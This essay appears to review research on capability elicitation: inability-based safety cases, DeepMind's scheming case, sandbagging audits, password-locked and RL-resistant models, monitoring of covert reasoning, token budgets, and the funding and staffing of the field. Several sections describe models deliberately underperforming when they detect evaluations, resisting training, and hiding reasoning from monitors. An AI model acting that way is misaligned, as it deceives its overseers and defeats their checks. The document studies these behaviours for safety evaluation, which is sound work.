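The worry in this domain is that a model could speed up AI development so much that people lose track of it. Until very recently, OpenAI argued that its models weren't capable enough to pose this risk. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra below "High" for self-improvement, partly because the model fixed only 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from the company's own research experiments, which was under the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later and quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" and points to stronger safeguards and internal security instead of inability.

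Anthropic still makes the claim, assessing the risk as low because Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and speeds up the company's research no more than the existing trend would predict. METR (2026) offers some outside support. It tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR had ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's finding under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

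The two companies' positions are compatible because their thresholds differ and full automation is a demanding standard. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in the months before its August report. A developer that can adjust a threshold can preserve or end an inability claim even if the model's abilities and the quality of testing stay the same.

I would expect elicitation science to add less here than in biology.

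The developers' staff use these models all day on the work in question and have a strong commercial reason to get the most out of them, so they are unlikely to miss a large ability for long. The exception is a model that holds back a little on everything, which Anthropic treats separately in its risk report as "diffuse sandbagging".

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most complete attempt to rule out scheming solely by arguing that the model is incapable of it. Outsiders have examined this inability argument more closely than any other. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues analyzed it in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

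The case has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the first premise is right, lacking either ability is enough to rule out severe harm, so a mistake about one of them doesn't invalidate the argument.

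Phuong and colleagues support the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests measure whether a model can reason about how people oversee it and get around that oversight. The situational awareness tests measure whether it can work out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them, for instance to remove a restriction on its actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough on both sets that Phuong and colleagues concluded it could not cause severe harm by scheming if Google DeepMind deployed it internally.

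Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, using a method from older safety-critical industries. They praised the case's clarity and the decision to publish the tests. To counter the developer's bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they had little contact with Google DeepMind. Their report is therefore closer to an argument against the system's safety than a balanced assessment.

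Some of their objections concern scope. The case did not define "severe harm," so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

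They then challenged the first premise with counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither required stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion line, and both events were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to hide its intent. But it might not have to hide it very well, since a single malicious change that looks careless can do as much damage as these accidents did. The premise that only top human-level stealth is dangerous therefore seems too strong.

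On the second premise, the reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that the model does badly at the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They developed their main doubts into three counter-cases.

1. The tests cannot bear the weight put on them. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind gave no proof that the model was not sandbagging, that the situational-awareness tests are narrow, and that the stealth tests overlap more than their number suggests. It is also unclear whether the claim covers the bare model or the model with tools and memory. More generally, they doubt that watching a model's behaviour can ever give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.
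2. The case leans on human oversight without describing it. Its authors compare the model with an employee under supervision, but a model works faster and produces more than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake together. The people checking it also get tired, rush and defer to machines.
3. Testing the product is not enough by itself. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation builds and runs its systems, and the case offers none.

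Better elicitation would help with part of the first counter-case. A sandbagging check that worked on uncooperative models would address one objection, and tests with realistic tools would address another. Better elicitation would not help with the second or third counter-case, or with the doubtful premise about stealth. The reviewers also noticed a problem specific to this kind of claim: the case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but the developer is working to create that ability because it makes the model more useful.

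### Inability inside other arguments

Inability is only one part of Anthropic's current argument about sabotage. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is an inability argument, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others include an alignment argument, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and a control argument, that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that are known or appear only in some contexts. An error in the first claim would not refute the others, though monitoring would have to work against a more capable model.

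The first claim is becoming harder to support. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A few weeks later, it described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Yet Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and evidence about their capabilities apparently didn't affect the estimate.

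OpenAI describes alignment as its "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself, with monitoring as a further layer. The monitoring depends on the claim that the model is unable to think through a complicated plan without leaving a trace, since otherwise reading its reasoning would be of little use. To test this, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing ordinary programming work, and to hide the answers in its code. The problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The model could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI infers that the model cannot conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

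That inference has the same weakness as any other from a failed attempt, since a model might succeed if it were trained for the task. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the mathematics problems the model could solve without written reasoning had grown from those that take a person 3.6 minutes to those that take about 31. AISI did not test whether the model evades monitors in practice, and it thinks the figure might be somewhat inflated. Still, the amount of reasoning that models can do unmonitored seems to be growing quickly, and developers need a good upper limit on it for as long as their safety argument includes monitoring.

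This is where the case for elicitation science looks strongest to me

, although the researchers who need it would probably describe their field as monitoring or control.

### How well developers justify their effort

Where a developer still argues that its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its testers tried hard enough to elicit that capability. Outside raters have given companies' written safety policies low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that gave one developer half marks for justifying its elicitation effort, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54%.

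Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, one of the lowest results, and many described their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable". This directly affects inability arguments, because a developer can't show that a model's score plus the elicitation gap stays below a threshold if nobody knows what the threshold stands for. Better elicitation would reduce uncertainty about what the model can do, but the threshold would still be vague.

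The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company that tests thoroughly but promises little in writing would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that companies published test results that often looked strong and then declared the model safe, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's September card does better on "Critical" biology, with a threshold for every test and some account of where it came from. But it still explains little about the most important step, from predicting how a protein behaves to designing a weapon. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are a lower bound and that further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability, but it doesn't estimate how much more. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which he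 says concedes several objections in its risk report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

Elicitation science could estimate the missing amount, and no other work on the list would. It is less certain that a company would publish the estimate or change a decision because of it.

### Weaker models and open weights

Developers release many models weaker than their strongest ones, and for these they still commonly use the old argument in a relative form. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 noted that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. A month later Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more biological risk than Mythos 5 and kept existing protections in place. For this argument, the developer needs to know only that the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already dealt with, so it doesn't need an absolute upper limit.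 The comparison holds if testers miss about as much in both models, but fails if they miss much more in the new one. A study that ran the same elicitation methods across several models could check for that cheaply.

Open-weight models are the clearest remaining case where the safety argument depends on inability, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters and access limits. Less than a month after OpenAI stopped arguing from inability in biology for ChatGPT agent, it made that argument for gpt-oss. Anthropic and OpenAI have switched to relying on safeguards for their strongest models, but developers of open-weight models mostly can't do the same. As open-weight models improve, their developers will have to prove inability more rigorously, keep the weights private or publish them without a convincing safety argument.

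## Measuring how much capability current methods miss

A developer that argues its model is safe because the model lacks dangerous abilities, as developers of open-weight models mostly have to, needs to know how much its tests may have missed. Researchers can measure this elicitation gap in two ways. They can hide an ability in a model and check how much of it a given method recovers, which measures the gap exactly but in an artificial case. Or they can put more effort into eliciting an ordinary model's abilities and see how much its score rises. This covers models people actually use, but gives only a minimum for the gap.

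### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard design for hiding an ability. The researchers fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. This "password-locked" model looks weak to anyone without the password. The researchers can use the password to measure the model's full ability, then score each elicitation method by how close it gets to that level without the password.

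*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes experiments on models with about seven billion weights, trained to hide their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The models were locked on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They were then fine-tuned on correct answers. On tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. The models recovered nearly all of their ability on every task except explaining mistakes, where a large gap remained.

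Poor demonstrations worked much less well, however many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama but still did much worse than they could with the password. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions from a real evaluation, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude and then tested it for dangerous abilities.

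*The Elicitation Game*, which also used password-locked models, compared training against refusals, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and prompting with worked examples. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over prompting because it changes the model's weights. A prompt can only elicit something the model already does in response to some text. The tester has to guess that text, and a failed guess gives little hint of a better one. Each step of fine-tuning compares the model's answer with a good one and shifts the weights to make the good one more likely. A model that can already program doesn't need to learn programming, only which of two habits to follow. This would also explain why demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each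 subject had its own password. The models seem to have learned to answer correctly in general, not just in the subject demonstrated.

### Looking for sandbagging without knowing the answer

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, came closer to real testing because the testers did not know which models were sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, and both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the models locked in 2024. The other three did not, though two had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion. A second team of the same size had to work out which models sandbagged and on which of five tests: general reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

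The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion without fine-tuning | Suspicion with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
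| Maple | Innocent, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the investigators were right about one model in five at first and two in five at the end. After the first phase, they said they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The percentages they gave probably overstate what they believed, because they got credit for catching a sandbagger only if they gave 90% or more. Even so, their suspicion of Yew is embarrassing. Yew was a copy of the small, trustworthy model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They suspected it because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

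Most of the mistakes in the first phase came from prompting. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. They treated a surprising jump in a model's score as a sign of sandbagging. But scores also jumped for models that weren't sandbagging, sometimes by more than Cedar's did, and different prompts suited different models. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the same methods had caught one of two sandbaggers with no false alarms.

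Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test worked far better. It raised Cedar's score above even the one it got with its password. The investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak with the hacking puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, so the poor final result was partly due to lack of time.

Oak's password had added only 13 points, though, so most of that 35-point gain came from something other than removing sandbagging. Innocent models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and most models reached nearly perfect scores in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always plays the same way and a model can copy the moves in the demonstration. The score doesn't separate the abilities that fine-tuning brought out from those it taught. This is tolerable for a developer making an inability argument, since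 overestimating a model's abilities errs on the side of caution, but it is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concludes that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommends that developers focus on removal for now.

Removing sandbagging still requires training on the right test. Training on demonstrations from one test raised Cedar's scores on others, but Oak, which sandbagged on a single test, improved on that test only when trained on it. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found little benefit from training on subjects outside the locked set. Clymer described the same weakness for small sets of dangerous tasks. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't help either and lowered most of their scores. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had more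 success with this technique, possibly because their training data was closer to the tests.

### Signals from inside the model

The investigators also had access to the models' internal computations. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it is being honest. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and the team would have reached somewhat better verdicts by relying on them more. But the double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab, and the probes missed the real sandbagging in Oak.

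After the game, the researchers tried two more techniques, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. The first was adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt whatever makes it underperform. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by an average of 9% of their original value where a model was sandbagging, but also by 4% where it wasn't, and the results varied too much to identify sandbagging in an individual case. The second technique used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. These found features related to errors and refusals in both sandbagging models. However, the most active feature in the unmodified Llama during the tests was also about refusing, so the method could have wrongly flagged a model that wasn't sandbagging. In this small set of tests, internal signals gave useful leads but fell well short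 of proof.

### When nobody can supply a good answer

All of the successes so far required correct answers for the model to learn from. When testers have none, as in original research, they can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's own attempts.

Many such methods have the model try a problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 16 attempts and a 10% chance of success, that is 81%, so the model can learn from most problems. If the chance is 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. In the rest, every attempt gets the same failing score, so none is above average and the training has nothing to reinforce.

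Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked models' hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad that good solutions rarely appeared. The locked models failed only because they were imitating a weak model, and none were trying to resist.

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could deliberately resist reinforcement learning, a behavior they call exploration hacking. They trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, to underperform on particular biology or programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. In the main programming experiment, the model passed about 65% of checks in ordinary use but about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower score when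 the underperformance had been trained in thoroughly, but it doubled or tripled the score of a less thoroughly trained version. On the biology questions, accuracy in the simulated evaluation fell even though reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

This result is serious for anyone who considers reinforcement learning the strongest form of elicitation, as the gpt-oss study more or less did. But the resistance came from training. When Jang and colleagues only instructed a model to do badly on one set of programming tasks, its score returned to normal within 100 steps.

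The resistant models were also fairly easy to handle in other ways. Ten steps of fine-tuning on good examples raised accuracy on the biology questions from 80% to 98%. In programming, around 100 steps were enough even for the most thoroughly trained version, using examples from a smaller model in the same family. This looks more hopeful than the disappointing 2024 result with Llama 7B, probably because Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's good answers. If so, testers can use a demonstrator weaker than the model they are testing, as long as they can recognise a correct answer. A second model that read only the outputs could also distinguish the resistant models from honest but weaker ones. Jang and colleagues call these results "encouraging but expected", because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training.

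Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models might do something similar without special training. Some did reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about how their training worked, and they did so more often when they came across that information themselves than when the instructions supplied it. The researchers think such models are limited more by a lack of inclination to act on this reasoning than by an inability to reason this way. This is reassuring for now, but inclinations can change from one model to the next.

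### Why planted abilities are an imperfect guide

As part of the locking, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to give good answers whenever the password appeared, which may have made the planted ability easier to elicit than one a model picked up in passing. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

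A password-locked model also has only one obstacle, while an ordinary model may fail because it has never combined two skills it has, or because it needs a tool or more time. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method covers only abilities that some prompt could have elicited. The method therefore can't show how much a web browser or a long run would add, and those may account for most of the capability that current methods miss in practice.

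Models trained to sandbag could be easier or harder to detect than a model that decided for itself to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises both possibilities. A model that made its own decision might adapt to its testers' efforts, which a trained reflex can't do, but it would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and a monitor might read that reasoning. The study's ten models across the two games and one team of investigators are also too few to establish a detection rate that a developer could use in a safety case.

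### How far scores rise on ordinary models

The best-known estimate of the gap in ordinary models comes from Davidson and colleagues (2023). They found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. These figures come from published results, and researchers are more likely to publish a technique that works. Each figure also measures the gain from adding one technique to a model that lacks it, so the figures don't show how much capability a competent test would miss.

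METR came closer to measuring that in March 2024, using 195 tasks for AI agents. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent propose eight actions at each step and take the one a second model rated highest. This raised the score to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work. However, the tasks weren't especially dangerous, and METR lacked full access to the model. Two publicly available agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless tester could still miss a good deal of a model's capability.

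METR's agents stopped improving before they reached its limit of 500,000 tokens, but newer models can benefit from larger budgets. Working with Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on hacking tasks, and that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this held elsewhere by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets on five other benchmarks.

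| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

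The two large averages combine widely different results across models, and the mathematics result is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because testers already start with large token budgets there. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens on the same benchmarks raised scores by about 25%. Testing software skills therefore misses little capability at the top of the usual budget range, but a lot at smaller budgets.

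The gap is largest in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The best models could reliably finish tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same steady rise, with no plateau, for attacks on simulated company and industrial networks. Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. AISI estimates that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the higher limit than at the lower one, so a developer that keeps its old limit will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

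McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple check for whether a test stopped too early. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the full budget and *y*(*B*/2) the score at half of it, the rate of improvement at the end of the test is

(*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything under one point as levelling off. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. Testers can work it out from runs they have already made, because they only need to know when each success came.

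### Attempts, feedback and tools

A curve that levels off shows only that using more of the same method doesn't help. On HealthBench, which seems to have no gains left in the table, the share of medical cases that the models handled well rose from 50% to 78% when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly added 9 points without feedback and 25 when it was told each time whether it was right.

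Whether gains like these belong in the elicitation gap depends on the attacker. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so a test that gives the model this feedback is realistic. A novice with ten plausible laboratory protocols usually can't tell which is the good one, so scoring the model on its best of ten would exaggerate the danger, though it would be about right for an expert who could pick out the good one.

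The best way to use a budget also changes from one generation of models to the next. Separate attempts helped older models more than newer ones, and on FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Developers can't keep using the same method, which is one reason to expect that this kind of research will still be needed.

Extra elicitation effort sometimes gains very little. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on offensive cybersecurity tasks but made no meaningful difference on defensive ones. METR found no difference when it replaced its own scaffold with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as the otherwise critical forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* acknowledges. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On school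 mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their first approach when they needed a different one, and a bigger budget won't reveal an ability that depends on a strategy the model never tries.

Tests can also be too easy. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of hacking puzzles, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks would take a person up to 12 hours. Better elicitation can't raise a score much when it is already near 100%, so measuring how much capability current methods miss in such models requires harder tasks.

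### Which errors research has reduced

The clearest success concerns token limits. A few fairly simple studies showed that larger budgets now raise hacking scores enough to matter, which testers had little reason to expect until recently. The studies also measured the error caused by testing with too small a budget and gave testers a way to check for it. Correcting the error mostly takes money. None of AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, and every further gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which falls as the budget grows and later rises again. This is a sensible guide to what an attacker with limited money would do, but a state wouldn't stop at the budget where each success is cheapest. Predicting the score at a large budget from cheaper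 runs would be more useful. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on it, and the steady relationship between budget and success in hacking gives some hope that it is possible.

Testers also have a good way to recover hidden abilities when they can supply correct examples. Experiments in 2024, 2025 and 2026 all found that a small amount of fine-tuning restores performance, in models of different sizes and with underperformance that was increasingly hard to remove. More studies of this kind would add little unless they used sandbagging that researchers had not induced themselves.

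Reinforcement learning looks less dependable than it did in 2024, because researchers have since tested it on models that resist it. Methods for detecting sandbagging, as opposed to removing it, remain unreliable. None of these experiments shows how to elicit an ability when testers can neither demonstrate the task nor grade the result. Two years of work have made that problem easier to describe but have produced little sign of a solution.

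Elicitation science seems quite tractable where people can recognise a correct answer, and unproven elsewhere. Those tractable areas only partly overlap with the decisions that still depend on a model being unable to do something. Hacking is the easiest domain to elicit well, but the leading developers no longer argue that their strongest models can't do it, so better methods there matter mainly for open-weight releases. For new biological weapons, testers can grade a model's predictions about proteins and train it to do better, but they can't safely grade the design of a weapon, and a claim of inability depends on both. It should be easier to measure how much a model can work out without leaving a trace that a monitor could read. Researchers can set mathematics problems with known answers, reward a model for solving them covertly, and see which ones it can solve.

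## Counting the money and the people

Funders rarely report what they spend on elicitation science. Grant lists and surveys of the field usually include it under "evaluations", along with running tests and building benchmarks, and evaluations as a whole have been well funded. Where the purpose of the grants is clear, most of that money went to benchmarks. Elicitation science probably employs fewer than a hundred people, compared with between 120 and 300 in interpretability, though all these figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

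### What the largest funder paid for

The most detailed count covers Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on a few hours' work in the funder's grants database, found $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. About $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarking, and the other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting and everything else.

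These figures don't show how much money, if any, went to research on elicitation. Evaluation as a whole looks well funded, but most of the grants in that category came from a single call for proposals to build benchmarks for language models. The analysis also classified most grants by name alone and includes a warning that it contains errors.

The share was high partly because other spending had fallen sharply. Technical safety grants for work other than evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis, offered some clarifications, and confirmed that many of the year's grants had come from the benchmark call. Another reader pointed out that the analysis left out a separate budget, which paid for much of Open Philanthropy's training of new safety researchers. The 68% therefore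 describes one unusual year and is weak evidence of what the funder generally prefers.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy had two calls for proposals open, one of which offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for improving capability evaluations. It covered benchmarks, the science of evaluations and outside testers' access to models. Its grantmaker reported plenty of strong applications to build benchmarks and a lot of easy progress still to make in the science. If that impression was right, elicitation science was shorter of good proposals than of money, though this doesn't explain why so few researchers proposed it.

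The other call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was for alignment and related research. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Its longer guide to those areas, *TAIS RFP*, marks seven as favourites. A third of the 21 areas concern "model transparency", which is mostly interpretability. Only one of the 21 is directly about sandbagging, and it isn't a favourite. That area covers whether a model could hide dangerous behaviour, not how testers could overcome it.

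That may not be neglect, because elicitation had its own call and parts of it also appear in this one under other names. One favourite area, on practical uses of interpretability, lists capability elicitation as a possible use. Another covers hidden meanings in a model's written reasoning, which bears on how much a model can work out without a monitor noticing. Control evaluations, also a favourite, need a red team that can get the strongest possible attack out of a model. A researcher with a good elicitation project could have applied under any of these headings, and a count of grants by heading would have missed it.

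### Smaller funds and the money available in 2026

Other funders have a similar preference for tests and benchmarks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million. In its latest round, the fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. They received more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Judging by the titles, five of the projects are evaluations, benchmarks or comparisons of people working with and without AI. The others include a detector for biological threats and a monitor for scheming. None of the titles mentions how well elicitation works.

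Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants totaling a little over $1 million in early 2026. The largest, according to its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), gave FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether models will manipulate people. Apart Research received $200,000 for similar tests. These tests partly measure what a model is willing to do, so not all the "evaluation" money pays for capability evaluation. The smallest grant, $63,000, was the closest to elicitation science. It went to the EvalEval Coalition, which has built a standard format for reporting results because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark when nobody records the testing conditions.

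British government funding follows a similar pattern. The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for alignment research. Its Challenge Fund, described in AISI's *Grants*, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security in general. AISI has also paid outsiders for new evaluations and agent scaffolding through a bounty programme, one of the few schemes that explicitly fund elicitation work. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academics, put about $10 million into AI safety science in 2025 and may spend twice that in 2026.

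All of these sums are small next to what philanthropists can now spend. Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety were roughly $400 million in 2025, and its total may reach about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may grow from $60 million to $350 million over the same period. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in this area in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. These are rough estimates that include policy work and training as well as research, and they count some money twice because funders give through one another. Even so, the $28 million of 2024 is now a poor guide to what a promising agenda could raise.

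Some of the new money has reached organisations that build benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The nonprofit built the FrontierMath benchmark but also tracks data centres and computing trends, and it can spend the grant on any of this work. Still, the grant is larger than Open Philanthropy's total funding for evaluations in 2024, according to the earlier count.

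METR mostly runs tests, though it also studies how to run them. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million and its operating budget at $8.2 million. The figures come from a machine-written summary, so they may be unreliable. If they are about right, one large grant to Epoch AI would have paid for more than two years of METR's work at its 2025 operating budget.

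### How many people work on it

Two surveys from 2025 estimate staff numbers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time equivalents work on each research agenda. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the staff at each organisation and assigns them all to one category. Its total for technical AI safety is about 600 people, twice its estimate for 2022.

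| Area | Arb Research, by agenda | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | More than 100 | 100, at METR, Apollo Research and AISI |
| Sandbagging | 10 to 50 | Not separate |
| Interpretability | 100 to 200 (reverse engineering), 50 to 100 (sparse coding) | 122, at ten organisations |
| Removing knowledge from models | 10 to 50 | Not separate |

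Reverse engineering means working out how a model computes its answers, and sparse coding is the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Many people do both, so adding the two ranges probably overstates the size of the interpretability field.

Sandbagging research is the only part of elicitation science with its own row in the table, and it has between a thirtieth and a half as many people as interpretability. That range includes the one-tenth ratio from the earlier budget example, but also ratios that would lead to quite different conclusions. Elicitation science also includes work on token limits, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which neither survey counts separately, so the true number of people is probably higher than the sandbagging figure. Some of the additional people are already counted in the capability-evaluation row.

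Arb Research's review lists "Science of Evals" as inactive, but the work seems to have continued. AISI, METR and several academic groups published studies in 2025 and 2026 of how testing methods change a model's score. They may not have used that label, or a reviewer with about two hours for each entry may have missed their work. The review also excludes misuse and general capability evaluations, where much of this research takes place.

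The count by organisation puts all 40 of the Anthropic staff it includes under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams for alignment, control and testing dangerous capabilities. It assigns only 15 people to OpenAI and 30 to Google DeepMind, and one reader thought the Google DeepMind figure should be above 40. The numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, followed by what the analysis calls an intuitive guess. Another reader noticed that successive versions had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the current count might be too low by half or more.

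There is no equally broad count for 2026. If the field kept growing at the analysis's estimated rate of 21% a year, it would now have about 730 technical staff. A few organisations publish more recent staff lists. METR's website names at least 25 technical staff, not counting leadership. The technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, first author on the study of password-locked models, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who worked on the 2023 review of techniques for improving models without retraining. A survey that classifies people by organisation would count both as evaluators, whatever they work on.

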